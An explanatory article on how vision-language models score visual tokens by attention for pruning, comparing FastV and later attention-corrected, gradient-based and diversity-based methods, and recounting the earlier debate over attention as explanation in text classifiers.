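# Do attention scores show which visual tokens a vision-language model relies on?

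## How visual tokens are scored by attention

A vision-language model takes an image and a text, usually a question or an instruction, and produces text in reply. It commonly combines a vision encoder, which turns the image into a list of vectors, with a language model, which processes those vectors alongside the vectors for the words. Each vector that represents a patch of the image is called a visual token. One image yields hundreds or thousands of visual tokens, and engineers who want to reduce computation usually start by estimating which ones the model could do without. They tend to base this estimate on attention, the mechanism by which tokens draw information from one another, and treat the tokens that receive little of it as less important. Researchers disagree about whether attention reliably shows which tokens matter.

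### From image to visual tokens

Much of the research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It combines a vision encoder of the CLIP family, the language model Vicuna, and a small two-layer network that connects them. The encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels on a side, and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 576 patches. The language model cannot use these vectors directly because its own word vectors are longer (5,120 numbers in the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes). The connector therefore converts them into a sequence of visual tokens with the same dimensions as word vectors, as in the original LLaVA of *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023).

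These tokens then go into the language model's input row by row, from the top of the image to the bottom. They follow the system prompt, a fixed text that sets the model's general behaviour, and precede the user's question, which is split into text tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model processes this input as it would pure text. It is a decoder, meaning it produces the answer one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it.

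Most tokens in this sequence are visual. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* that LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 visual tokens, while the text typically has fewer than 100. LLaVA-NeXT, a successor for higher-resolution images, splits the image into sub-images and encodes each one separately, producing up to 2,880 visual tokens. Video inputs produce even more tokens.

Every one of these tokens passes through every layer of the decoder, and that costs computation. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, estimate the arithmetic in one layer as

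$$4nd^2 + 2n^2d + 2ndm,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $d$ the length of their vectors and $m$ the width of the layer's feed-forward network. Papers on the subject usually stress the middle term, which grows with the square of $n$. At the sizes above it is not yet the main expense: with $d$ = 5,120 it comes to about 6% of the first term for 576 tokens and 28% for 2,880, and it overtakes the first term only beyond some 10,000 tokens. For a single image, then, most of the saving comes simply from pushing fewer vectors through the network.

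Pruning means dropping low-scoring visual tokens during inference, while the trained model is answering. The retention rate is the fraction of visual tokens that remain. Researchers still work on this problem with newer models. *Sparsity-Adaptive Mixture-of-Depth for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a new token-reduction method on Qwen3.5-4B at retention rates as low as 5%.

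### The attention weight

The decoder is a stack of layers (32 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5). In each layer, attention first moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately.

For the attention step, three learned matrices turn the vector of each token $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query of one token and the key of another together determine how strongly the first draws on the second. The value is what it draws. In symbols, the attention weight that token $i$ gives token $j$, and the resulting output for token $i$, are

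$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and key point in similar directions. Dividing it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each vector, keeps it from getting too large. The softmax (the exponentials and the division by their sum) turns the scaled products into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values, weighted by these numbers.

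The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Since the image comes before the question, nothing in the question can change the vectors of the visual tokens. Information can still flow from the image into the question's tokens and on to the answer.

Each layer runs this computation in several heads in parallel, each with its own three matrices. The 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a single pair of tokens has 1,024 attention weights across the network, and these can differ. To get one number per visual token, one has to choose a layer, which tokens' attention to count, and how to combine the heads.

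### The score and its variants

The most common choice counts attention from one place only, the final text token, which is the last token of the prompt. At a given layer with $H$ heads, the score of visual token $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{(h)}_{\text{last},\,j}\,,$$

the plain average over heads of the weight that the final text token gives it. Zhang and colleagues use the name "last attention" for this quantity. The scores of all the visual tokens add up to less than 1, because the final text token also spreads attention over the system prompt, the question and itself. For a ranking this does not matter, since only the order counts.

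It makes sense to score visual tokens by the attention they receive from the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from the vector at that position. Whatever the image contributes to that word has to reach that position, directly or through other tokens. The causal mask also makes it the only prompt token that can draw on all the others. Using it alone takes less computation too, since only one query is compared with the keys of the visual tokens, instead of every token with every other.

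A second variant averages over all the text tokens of the question, because the last token is often a punctuation mark or part of a fixed template, while words such as "sign" or "bus" may point more directly to the relevant patch. *E2S-Pruner* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the raw products of queries and keys, before the softmax. The softmax doesn't change the order of the patches for one query in one head, but when the average covers several heads or text tokens, averaging before the softmax can rank the patches differently from averaging after it.

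Averaging over all tokens, text and visual, includes the attention that patches give one another. The causal mask favors earlier patches in this average, because a patch in the top row can receive attention from every patch after it, while the last patch can receive it only from itself and the text. Takezoe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LearnPruner*, compared the options in LLaVA-1.5 and found that pruning was markedly worse when the scores included attention from visual tokens than when they used attention from the text alone.

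The remaining variant uses attention from the vision encoder instead of the language model. Many vision encoders add a class token, an extra token meant to summarise the whole image. The encoder has no causal mask, so the class token can attend to every patch, and its attention to each patch, again averaged over heads, is that patch's score. For encoders without a class token, Zhang and colleagues use the average attention that a patch receives from all the others. Both scores are computed before the question is processed, so the ranking of the patches is the same whether the question is about the colour of a roof or the number on a bus.

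### FastV

In March 2024, Chen and colleagues published FastV, the first method to rank visual tokens by attention inside the language model. Earlier methods had dropped tokens inside transformers that process only images.

Chen and colleagues measured how attention from the output tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B was divided among the system prompt, the image, the question and the answer so far, using 1,000 image-text pairs. Image tokens made up 64% of the input, but after the second layer the system prompt received 85% of the attention. On average, each system prompt token received 472 times as much attention as each image token. They concluded that image tokens contribute little to the output in the deeper layers, and proposed removing many of them there.

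That conclusion infers that tokens contribute little because they receive little attention, an inference that later work disputes. Their own explanation of the pattern is more careful than the simplified version of it. They suppose that the early layers gather what matters in the image into a few "anchor" tokens elsewhere in the sequence, and that the deeper layers then draw on those tokens. If so, a visual token with a low weight in layer 20 may have already contributed its information in layer 1.

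FastV has two settings, a layer $K$ and a percentage $R$, and needs no retraining. It runs as follows:

1. Layers 1 to $K$ process the full sequence as usual.
2. At layer $K$, each visual token receives its attention score.
3. The method sorts the visual tokens by score and drops the lowest $R$%.
4. The remaining layers process the surviving visual tokens, which keep their original position numbers, together with all the text.

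Setting $K$ = 2 and $R$ = 50% removes 288 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens after the second layer. This cuts computation by about 45% and barely changes the average benchmark score.

A made-up example shows the selection at work. Suppose an image has only five visual tokens, the decoder has two heads per layer, and the question is what a sign in the picture says. At layer $K$ the final text token gives these weights:

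| Visual token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (sky) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| B (edge of the sign) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| C (lettering) | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| D (wall) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| E (pavement) | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The scores add up to 0.32, and the other 0.68 of the final token's attention goes to text. With $R$ = 60%, the retention rate is 40%, so FastV keeps the two highest-scoring tokens, E and C, and puts them back in their original order, C before E. FastV drops token B, even though it has the second-largest weight in head 1's column, because its weight in head 2 is close to zero. Qian and colleagues object to plain averaging because it hides such differences between heads and can remove a patch that is important in only one of them.

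The example uses the final text token. FastV's released code does the same, but in the paper, Chen and colleagues define the criterion as "the average attention-score one token received from all other tokens". In April 2024 a user of the code repository, feiyu12138 (2024), pointed out in *Average Attention or Attention on last token?* that the code computes attention from the last token only, and the discussion that followed did not contradict this. Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Feather the Throttle*, also report that the last text token supplies the score in practice. Among later descriptions, *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) follows the code, and Takezoe and colleagues follow the paper. A result about "FastV" may therefore concern either score.

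The repository discussion also gives a practical reason for using the last token to rank visual tokens. To avoid repeating work, a decoder normally caches the keys and values of earlier tokens and computes a query only for the newest token at each new step, so after the first step no other query is available for ranking. According to the FastV repository, the original version prunes again for every word of the answer, so from the second word on, the last token used for ranking is the latest output token rather than the end of the question. The version with a cache prunes once, during the first pass, and uses the same remaining visual tokens for every later word.

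*PyramidDrop* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the decoder into stages. At the end of each stage, it drops a fixed share of the remaining visual tokens, choosing those that receive the least attention from the last token of the instruction. With four stages and a share of one half, LLaVA-1.5 would process 576, 288, 144 and 72 visual tokens in successive stages.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *SparseVLM*, argue that many words in a question have nothing to do with the picture, so they score visual tokens by averaging attention only from text tokens whose similarity to the image is above the mean. They also vary the number of tokens they drop from layer to layer, and merge some of the dropped tokens into a few compact ones.

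### Influence

An attention score comes from watching the model run once. To learn whether the model relies on a token, one has to interfere: remove the token or alter it, run the model again and compare. The influence of visual token $j$ is the size of the resulting change,

$$I_j = D\big(f(V, T),\; f(V \setminus \{j\}, T)\big),$$

where $V$ is the set of visual tokens, $T$ the text, $f$ the model's output and $D$ some measure of difference, such as the drop in the probability of the original answer. An experiment that removes or blanks part of the input or the model in this way is an ablation.

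The definition leaves open when a token is removed and which other tokens are present. Removing a token before the first layer deletes everything it could have contributed, but removing it after layer 2 leaves in the sequence whatever other tokens had already drawn from it. If two patches show the same stretch of lettering, removing either one alone may change nothing, while removing both may make the answer wrong. Pruning removes hundreds of tokens together, so it has to choose a set. *Beyond Attention or Similarity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem this way, as finding the subset of a given size that changes the model's output least.

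Searching for that subset directly is infeasible because there are about $10^{172}$ ways to choose 288 tokens out of 576. Even measuring the influence of each token separately takes 576 extra runs for every image and question, which defeats the purpose of saving computation. Attention weights require no extra runs because the model already computes them during a normal run.

Researchers use the attention score as a stand-in for a token's effect on the model's response, and some say so explicitly. Zhang and colleagues, who present SparseVLM, aim to estimate the effect of deleting a single token, and they use attention because it already relates the text to the image. *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the security of pruned models, explains that attention is popular because "it directly reflects each visual token's contribution to the model's response".

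That is a claim one can test. Rank the visual tokens by score, rank them again by influence, and measure the agreement with a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders through 0 for unrelated ones to -1 for a complete reversal. The usual version, Spearman's, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j \delta_j^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

with $\delta_j$ the difference between the two ranks of token $j$ and $n$ now the number of visual tokens. Kendall's version counts pairs instead: the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A score is faithful if it ranks tokens as their influence ranks them.

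Suppose that removing each of the five tokens on its own lowers the probability of the right answer by 30 percentage points for C, 12 for B, 5 for D, 2 for A and 1 for E. The order by influence is then C, B, D, A, E, while the order by attention was E, C, B, D, A. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is exactly 0 and Kendall's is 0.2, even though they differ only in where they place E, the pavement token. One misplaced token can lower the correlations this much because the list is so short. With 576 tokens, it would barely change them, and a low correlation would mean that the rankings differed throughout.

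The question for real models is whether attention scores rank visual tokens in order of influence. Pruning could work without a fully faithful ranking, since the score only has to place the right tokens above the cutoff. In the example, pruning by attention score keeps the lettering and the pavement but discards the edge of the sign.

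## Three views of what the scores are worth

Researchers respond to mistakes like this one in three ways. Some accept them because attention scores take almost no computation. Others attribute them to biases in attention and try to correct those biases. A third group thinks attention is the wrong quantity to use and chooses tokens by some other measure.

### Attention as a good enough proxy

The argument for using the scores as they stand starts from the decoder's design. Only attention carries information from one position to another, so anything the image contributes to the answer must pass through attention weights. Each weight multiplies a value vector, so a weight near zero means a contribution near zero unless the value vector is exceptionally large. A patch that the text tokens don't attend to can still pass information to other patches, but that information reaches the answer only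 if the text tokens attend to those patches.

FastV ranks visual tokens by their scores at a single layer, $K$, and removes the low-scoring ones from every later layer. This works only if the ranking also predicts which tokens the text will draw on in those later layers. Dhouib, Vanier and colleagues (2025), in *PACT*, doubt that one layer's queries and keys can predict this, since each layer focuses on different aspects of the visual tokens.

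Reading attention weights also adds some overhead, even though the model computes them anyway. Most current models run on FlashAttention, which saves time and memory by never storing the full table of weights, so a method that needs the weights has to switch it off or compute them again. Dhouib and colleagues raise this objection, as do Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) in *Stop Looking for "Important Tokens" in Multimodal Language Models*. The objection concerns memory more than speed. In Wen and colleagues' timing on LLaVA-NeXT, FastV finished an 18-minute run four seconds behind their attention-free method, while Dhouib and colleagues found that on another model FastV's peak memory exceeded that of full-token inference. Scores from the final text token should add the least overhead, because they need only one row of the table.

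The last premise, that high-scoring tokens are more useful than the rest, is empirical. Chen and colleagues tested it by dropping half of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens at random after layer 2 instead of by score. Results fell on all four benchmarks, but by less than two points on each. When half the tokens remain, a random selection works nearly as well, so the test is weak evidence about the quality of the ranking. They also deleted the first half of the system prompt, which draws most of the attention in deep layers, and the model could no longer give valid answers on two of the benchmarks. This result fits the idea that attention marks what the model needs, but it compares text with image and doesn't show how well attention ranks image patches against each other.

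FastV's successors still rank visual tokens by attention but add some protection against ranking errors. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists several. TokenCarve and iLLaVA both rank visual tokens by attention from the output position and merge tokens to limit what pruning loses. TokenCarve also estimates how much information each token adds to the whole. HiMAP uses attention from the text in shallow layers and attention among the visual tokens in deeper ones. Ranking errors also do less harm when a large share of the visual tokens is kept, such as half.

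### A real signal with removable distortions

Zhao and colleagues agree that attention from the text picks out relevant patches, but they think two tendencies of language models distort it. The decoder favours tokens that come later in the sequence, which in an image means the lower rows. It also gives high weights to padding, the blank filler that brings an image to the required shape. They write the score of visual token $i$ as a product,

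$$a_i = b_i \cdot \hat a_i,$$

where $b_i$ depends only on the token's place and $\hat a_i$ on what it depicts. If $b_i$ is the same for every image, averaging scores over many images should reveal it, since the content varies and the bias doesn't.

The raw average is noisy and works only for a fixed number of tokens, so Zhao and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve, $f(x) = \mu e^{\sigma x}$, where $x$ runs from 0 at the start of the image to 1 at the end. They divide each token's score by the curve's value at that token's position and set the scores of padding tokens to zero. Only $\sigma$, the steepness of the curve, affects the ranking, because $\mu$ scales every score equally. If $\sigma = 1.5$, the curve is more than three times as high near the bottom of the image ($x = 0.9$) as near the top ($x = 0.1$), so a patch near the bottom with a score of 0.004 ranks below a patch near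 the top with a score of 0.002. The correction raised the average accuracy of each of the six attention-based methods they tried on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The weak point is the assumption that content averages out. Photographs often have sky at the top and objects lower down, so part of the average trend may be content, and dividing by the curve would remove that too. *D2Pruner* (2025) avoids this problem by recording the final text token's attention when the input contains no meaningful visual information and using that as the bias to divide by.

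In *PosPrune*, Wang, Li and colleagues correct for position bias by subtraction rather than division. They assume that attention in layer 2 of LLaVA-1.5 reflects both position bias and the task, while attention in layer 20 reflects mainly the task, so they estimate the bias as the difference between the two, averaged over many images. They fit a polynomial to this difference using 800 images and subtract the fitted value from each shallow-layer score. Because separate groups of images, including one from a different benchmark, gave closely matching curves, they conclude that the bias comes from the model's architecture.

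Division and subtraction can't both be exactly right, because they can rank the same patches differently. If a patch at the top and a patch at the bottom each have twice the usual score for their position, dividing by the usual score ranks them equal, but subtracting it ranks the bottom patch higher because usual scores are higher there. Which correction fits better depends on how position bias and content combine inside the model, and good benchmark results for either method don't show how they combine.

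Another approach is to avoid the distorted scores and measure attention elsewhere. In *Beyond Text-Visual Attention*, Zhang and colleagues use visual cues from the image itself, including the class token's attention in the vision encoder. Zhao and colleagues object that such a score can't identify the patches that matter to a particular question. Takezoe and colleagues add that the class token often attends to uninformative background. They prefer attention from the text, which they find less prone to position bias than attention among visual tokens, and they measure it in the decoder's middle layers.

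Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Matters*, also recommend the middle layers. Their explanation is that the decoder has to process the question and the image together for a while before attention from the text can single out the patches that bear on the answer. Waiting is expensive, however. A method that keeps every visual token until halfway through the decoder can save at most half of the computation spent on them. Kang and colleagues therefore prune twice:

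1. Before the decoder, they rank the visual tokens by attention in the vision encoder. They keep the number they finally want plus a reserve, by default a fifth of the tokens they would otherwise have dropped.
2. Halfway through the decoder, they add up the attention that each surviving token receives from all the text tokens, and keep the highest scorers.

With 1,000 visual tokens and a final retention rate of 20%, the encoder's ranking passes 360 tokens to the decoder, and attention from the text later selects 200 of those. The 160 extra tokens keep some lower-ranked patches available until the model can use the question to judge their relevance. The 640 patches that the encoder ranks lowest are removed before then, even if the question depends on them. Takezoe and colleagues address the same problem by training a small network to make the early cut, instead of using the class token's attention.

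### Measuring the response to a change

The methods so far all assume that attention contains the right information if one reads it properly. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correlation*, start from the effect that pruning is supposed to keep small. They define a token's importance as the change in the model's response when they set that token's vector to zero,

$$C_i = \left| F(V, T) - F(V^{(i \leftarrow 0)}, T) \right|, \qquad F = \log p(y^* \mid V, T),$$

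where $V^{(i \leftarrow 0)}$ is the set of visual tokens with token $i$ zeroed and $y^*$ is a fixed word that serves as the target. This is nearly the definition of influence given earlier. The difference is that a zeroed token keeps its place in the sequence and can still take up some attention, while a pruned token is gone.

Zheng and colleagues also prove that attention weights alone can't determine this quantity. They construct two small networks with identical attention weights and show that zeroing the same token in both changes the output of only one. They add that the proof doesn't show that a response-based score is better than attention in real models.

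Computing $C_i$ exactly takes an extra run for each token. Their method, CAPruner, estimates it from a gradient, which gives the rate at which the response changes as each entry of a token's vector changes. It works as follows:

1. The model processes the prompt up to one layer past the first pruning layer. Applying the model's output stage to the final text token there gives an early guess at the next word, which becomes $y^*$.
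2. A backward pass through these layers gives the gradient of $\log p(y^*)$ with respect to every visual token at once.
3. The score of token $i$ is $\lVert \nabla_{v_i} F_e \odot v_i \rVert_2$, where $F_e$ is the early version of $F$. This means multiplying each entry of the token's vector by its gradient and taking the length of the resulting list.
4. The method adjusts the scores using statistics gathered beforehand on how the sensitivities of visual and text tokens vary together.
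5. At each pruning layer it combines these scores with a fresh gradient, computed by looking one layer ahead, and drops the lowest-scoring tokens.

Adding up the products in step 3 would give the standard first-order estimate of the change from zeroing the token. Taking their length instead prevents positive and negative entries from cancelling: products of 3 and -3 add up to 0 but have a length of about 4.2. However, the score then no longer estimates $C_i$ itself, and the hope is that it still ranks tokens in the same order. The score also depends on the early guess. If later layers change that guess, the score measures sensitivity for a word that the model never produces.

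*ZOO-Prune* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates each visual token's sensitivity without gradients. It adds a small random vector to the token, subtracts the same vector from the original token, passes both versions through the connector between the vision encoder and the decoder, and measures how far apart the results are. The token's sensitivity is the average over 64 random vectors. This takes little compute because the connector is small, but the connector comes before the decoder and does not receive the question. The score therefore shows how strongly the connector amplifies changes to a patch, which may have little to do with how the answer depends on that patch. Kim and colleagues support using the connector by showing that its sensitivity rankings correlate moderately with rankings from the vision encoder, but neither set of rankings involves the answer.

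In an example from Kang and colleagues, the question was about the brand name on a calculator, and ZOO-Prune kept the calculator's prominent features but discarded the region with the name. Of the two methods, CAPruner arguably comes closer to measuring influence, though it too uses an approximation.

### Choosing a set

Wen and colleagues object to ranking tokens one at a time, whatever score is used, because a ranking assumes that a token's value doesn't depend on which other tokens remain. If two patches look alike, dropping one should make the other more valuable, but a fixed score wouldn't change.

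This objection applies to influence as much as to attention, though the errors go in opposite directions. If two patches contain the same lettering, ranking by attention may keep both when one would be enough. Ranking by individual influence puts both near the bottom, since each can stand in for the other, and may discard both. Selecting patches by their individual scores can therefore produce a bad set even when the scores are perfectly faithful.

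*DivPrune* (Alvar, Singh and colleagues, 2025) directly chooses which set of visual tokens to keep. It treats two tokens as redundant if their vectors point in similar directions, and defines the distance between them as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It aims for the set of a given size whose closest pair is as far apart as possible. It starts with the token whose nearest neighbour is farthest away, then repeatedly adds the token farthest from its nearest already chosen token.

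The five patches of the earlier example show how this works. Suppose their distances are:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sky) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B (edge of the sign) | | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C (lettering) | | | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D (wall) | | | | 0.1 |
| E (pavement) | | | | |

DivPrune picks the sky first, because even its nearest neighbour is 0.5 away. It picks the lettering second, at a distance of 0.9 from the sky. With room for a third token, it adds the pavement and leaves out the wall, which looks almost the same. DivPrune doesn't use the question, so it would keep the sky and drop the edge of the sign even if the question were about the sign's shape.

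Wen and colleagues' own method, DART, makes fewer comparisons. It picks a few "pivot" tokens, eight in their main experiments, and keeps the visual tokens least similar to them. With the pavement as the only pivot and room for one more token, DART keeps the lettering. Unlike DivPrune, it doesn't compare the other tokens it keeps with each other, so two near-duplicates can both stay if neither resembles a pivot.

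The choice of pivots mattered little. Random pivots worked almost as well as the best ones, and two ways of choosing pivots gave similar accuracy even though the sets of tokens they kept overlapped by less than half on average. Wen and colleagues infer that many different sets of tokens can work for an image, provided they avoid duplication, and that no single set is the important one.

DART also comes with a proof that if every dropped token lies within some small distance of a kept one, the model's output changes by at most a constant times that distance. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly to changes in the set of tokens, where the measure of change ignores how many copies of a token are present. Attention does depend on the number of copies, so the theorem supports DART less well than the experiments do. For example, a hundred near-identical patches of sky take a larger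 share of the softmax than one does, so dropping ninety-nine of them shifts the weighted average even though a close match remains.

CDPruner, which Zhang and colleagues describe in *Beyond Attention or Similarity*, brings the question back in. It gives each visual token a relevance $r_i$ between 0 and 1, based on how similar its vector is to that of the instruction, and looks for the set $S$ that maximises

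$$\Big(\prod_{i \in S} r_i^2\Big) \det(L_S),$$

where $L_S$ is the table of cosine similarities between the tokens in $S$. The determinant is 1 when the vectors are all at right angles and 0 when two of them point the same way. For two tokens with similarity $s$ it is simply $1 - s^2$.

Suppose the relevance is 1 for the lettering, 0.8 for the edge of the sign and 0.3 for the pavement. The lettering and the edge have a similarity of 0.7, so together they score 0.64 × 0.51, or about 0.33. The lettering and the pavement have a similarity of only 0.2, but they score 0.09 × 0.96, or about 0.09. CDPruner adds one token at a time, choosing the one that increases the product most, so after the lettering it picks the edge over the pavement. It succeeds in this example because the made-up relevance values are sensible. Relevance is again a score for each token alone, and whether it tracks influence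 is as uncertain as it is for attention.

Diversity-based methods assume that similarity between the encoder's vectors is a suitable guide to redundancy, as *Centering before Pruning* (2026) points out. If all the vectors share a large common component, they point in roughly the same direction, and the angles between them reflect less of what the patches show. Diversity-based methods also don't always outperform attention-based ones. In the results that *Script* (2025) reports for InternVL3-8B with a fifth of its visual tokens, FastV kept about 93% of full-token performance and DivPrune about 83%, with large gaps on charts and text recognition. *Don't Just Chase "Highlighted Tokens" in MLLMs* (Zou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises attention for selecting clusters of similar patches, but also reports that random selection failed on questions about text in images. Its method spreads the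 retained tokens over different regions of the image but still uses the class token's attention within each region.

Many recent methods mix the approaches in this way. PosPrune corrects attention for position and then penalises tokens similar to those already chosen, and ZOO-Prune multiplies a token's sensitivity by its distance from the chosen set. When such a hybrid performs well, it is hard to attribute the result to any one idea.

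### Where the views part

The most direct disagreement is about whether attention scores match influence. Zheng and colleagues prove that they need not, but it takes measurement to find out how far the two diverge in a trained model, and whether correcting for position brings the ranking of tokens by attention closer to the ranking by influence. A correction might improve accuracy just by spreading the retained tokens over more of the image, as advocates of diversity would expect.

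The choice of where and when to read the scores is partly practical. FastV reads them early because early pruning saves more computation, while Takezoe and colleagues and Kang and colleagues think the early scores are too poor to rely on. If they are right, a bad result for attention at layer 2 isn't evidence against attention at layer 16.

All sides cite benchmark accuracy, but it is doubtful how much that proves. If two sets of tokens can score equally well while sharing less than half their tokens, a high score after pruning shows that the remaining tokens were enough, but not that the model relied on them when it had the whole image.

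Attention scores need to be more reliable when someone may deliberately manipulate the images. A proxy that usually works on ordinary photographs may be good enough for saving computation, but an attacker can search for images where the attention scores don't match the tokens' influence on the model's output.

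## The earlier dispute over attention as explanation in text models

Five years before FastV, researchers in natural language processing were arguing about whether attention weights show which words a model relies on. Many papers printed a sentence with its highly weighted words shaded and presented the shading as an explanation of the model's prediction. The models were mostly small text classifiers, unlike today's vision-language models, but several of the tests used in that debate closely resemble those later used on visual tokens.

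### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the assumption on three kinds of task: classifying texts (such as film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge notes), answering questions about a passage, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word $t$. Because the network carries information along as it reads, each vector can contain traces of every other word. A single attention layer then assigns the vectors weights $\alpha_t$ that add up to 1, and the output layer works from the weighted average. For a yes-or-no task the prediction is

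$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t z_t\Big), \qquad z_t = \theta \cdot h_t,$$

where $\theta$ holds the output layer's learned parameters and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Each $z_t$ is a single number, the evidence that the vector of word $t$ contributes.

A word's influence is how much the prediction changes when that word is removed. Kendall's correlation between the ranking of words by influence and the ranking by attention averaged about 0.3 on film reviews and 0.16 on questions about CNN news stories, and across all the datasets it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. A value of 0.3 means that the two rankings agree on about 65% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Rankings by gradient agreed with attention about as weakly.

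The encoder seems to cause much of the mismatch between attention and gradients. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a network that transforms each word separately, the average correlation between the two rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Attention weights apply to vectors, but a heatmap shows them on words, and after a BiLSTM the vector at "waste" also carries information about the surrounding words.

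Long texts also contain many irrelevant words whose importance ranking is close to arbitrary, which can lower a rank correlation. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but argue that the same noise should have weakened the agreement between leave-one-out influence and gradients, which was generally much stronger. They allow that attention may identify the few most important words correctly and misorder the rest.

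Their other experiments changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model gave "waste" a high weight and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights among the words typically moved that probability by only 0.006. For each text, Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. For the film review, it found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same prediction.

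One exception was discharge notes that indicated diabetes. Moving the attention weights usually changed the prediction for these notes, probably because a few words in them are enough to establish the diagnosis.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the experiments with altered weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

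Under the formula above, new weights leave the prediction unchanged as long as they add up to 1 and give the same total evidence. An average film review in the dataset has 179 words, and so 179 weights, which these two conditions leave free to change in 177 independent directions. If the encoder has spread the verdict so evenly that every $z_t$ is about -4.6, then every set of weights gives a prediction of about 0.01. There are therefore alternative weights for the search to find in almost any text, whether or not the original weights are informative. Question answering on CNN stories, where the model chooses among many possible answers, was harder to manipulate by shuffling.

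Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on yes-or-no tasks with the same kind of BiLSTM. They first gave every word the same weight during training and testing. If a model does just as well that way, it doesn't need attention, and there is little for the weights to explain. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on a set of newsgroup posts, so they dropped both datasets. The newsgroup posts had also produced the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's experiments. On the diabetes notes, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

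They also trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it. Attention varied little on short film-review sentences but a great deal on notes about patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less surprising.

The third test used a simpler network that processes each word in isolation, with attention weights imposed from outside. If the BiLSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should not help another network. The last row of the table uses weights from the fourth test, which trained a model to have misleading attention.

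| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the misleading model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better on all four datasets with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task. This does not show that the BiLSTM itself relied on those words as much as its weights suggest.

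The misleading model answers the objection that no trained model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained it to minimise

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where the first term measures how far its predictions differ from the original model's, the second how far its attention differs, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. On film reviews this worked well: the average divergence in attention reached 0.615, close to the maximum, while the F1 score stayed at 0.905. On diabetes notes a similar divergence brought the score down to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can be manipulated, though less freely than the text-by-text search had suggested. The misleading weights were also mostly poor guides for the simple network.

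The reply considerably weakens the argument from alternative weights, but not the evidence from the low correlations. Those correlations are the results closest to the question about visual tokens, because leaving out one word at a time measures each word's influence directly.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the disagreement was about what an explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may trust the forecast for reasons that played no part in it.

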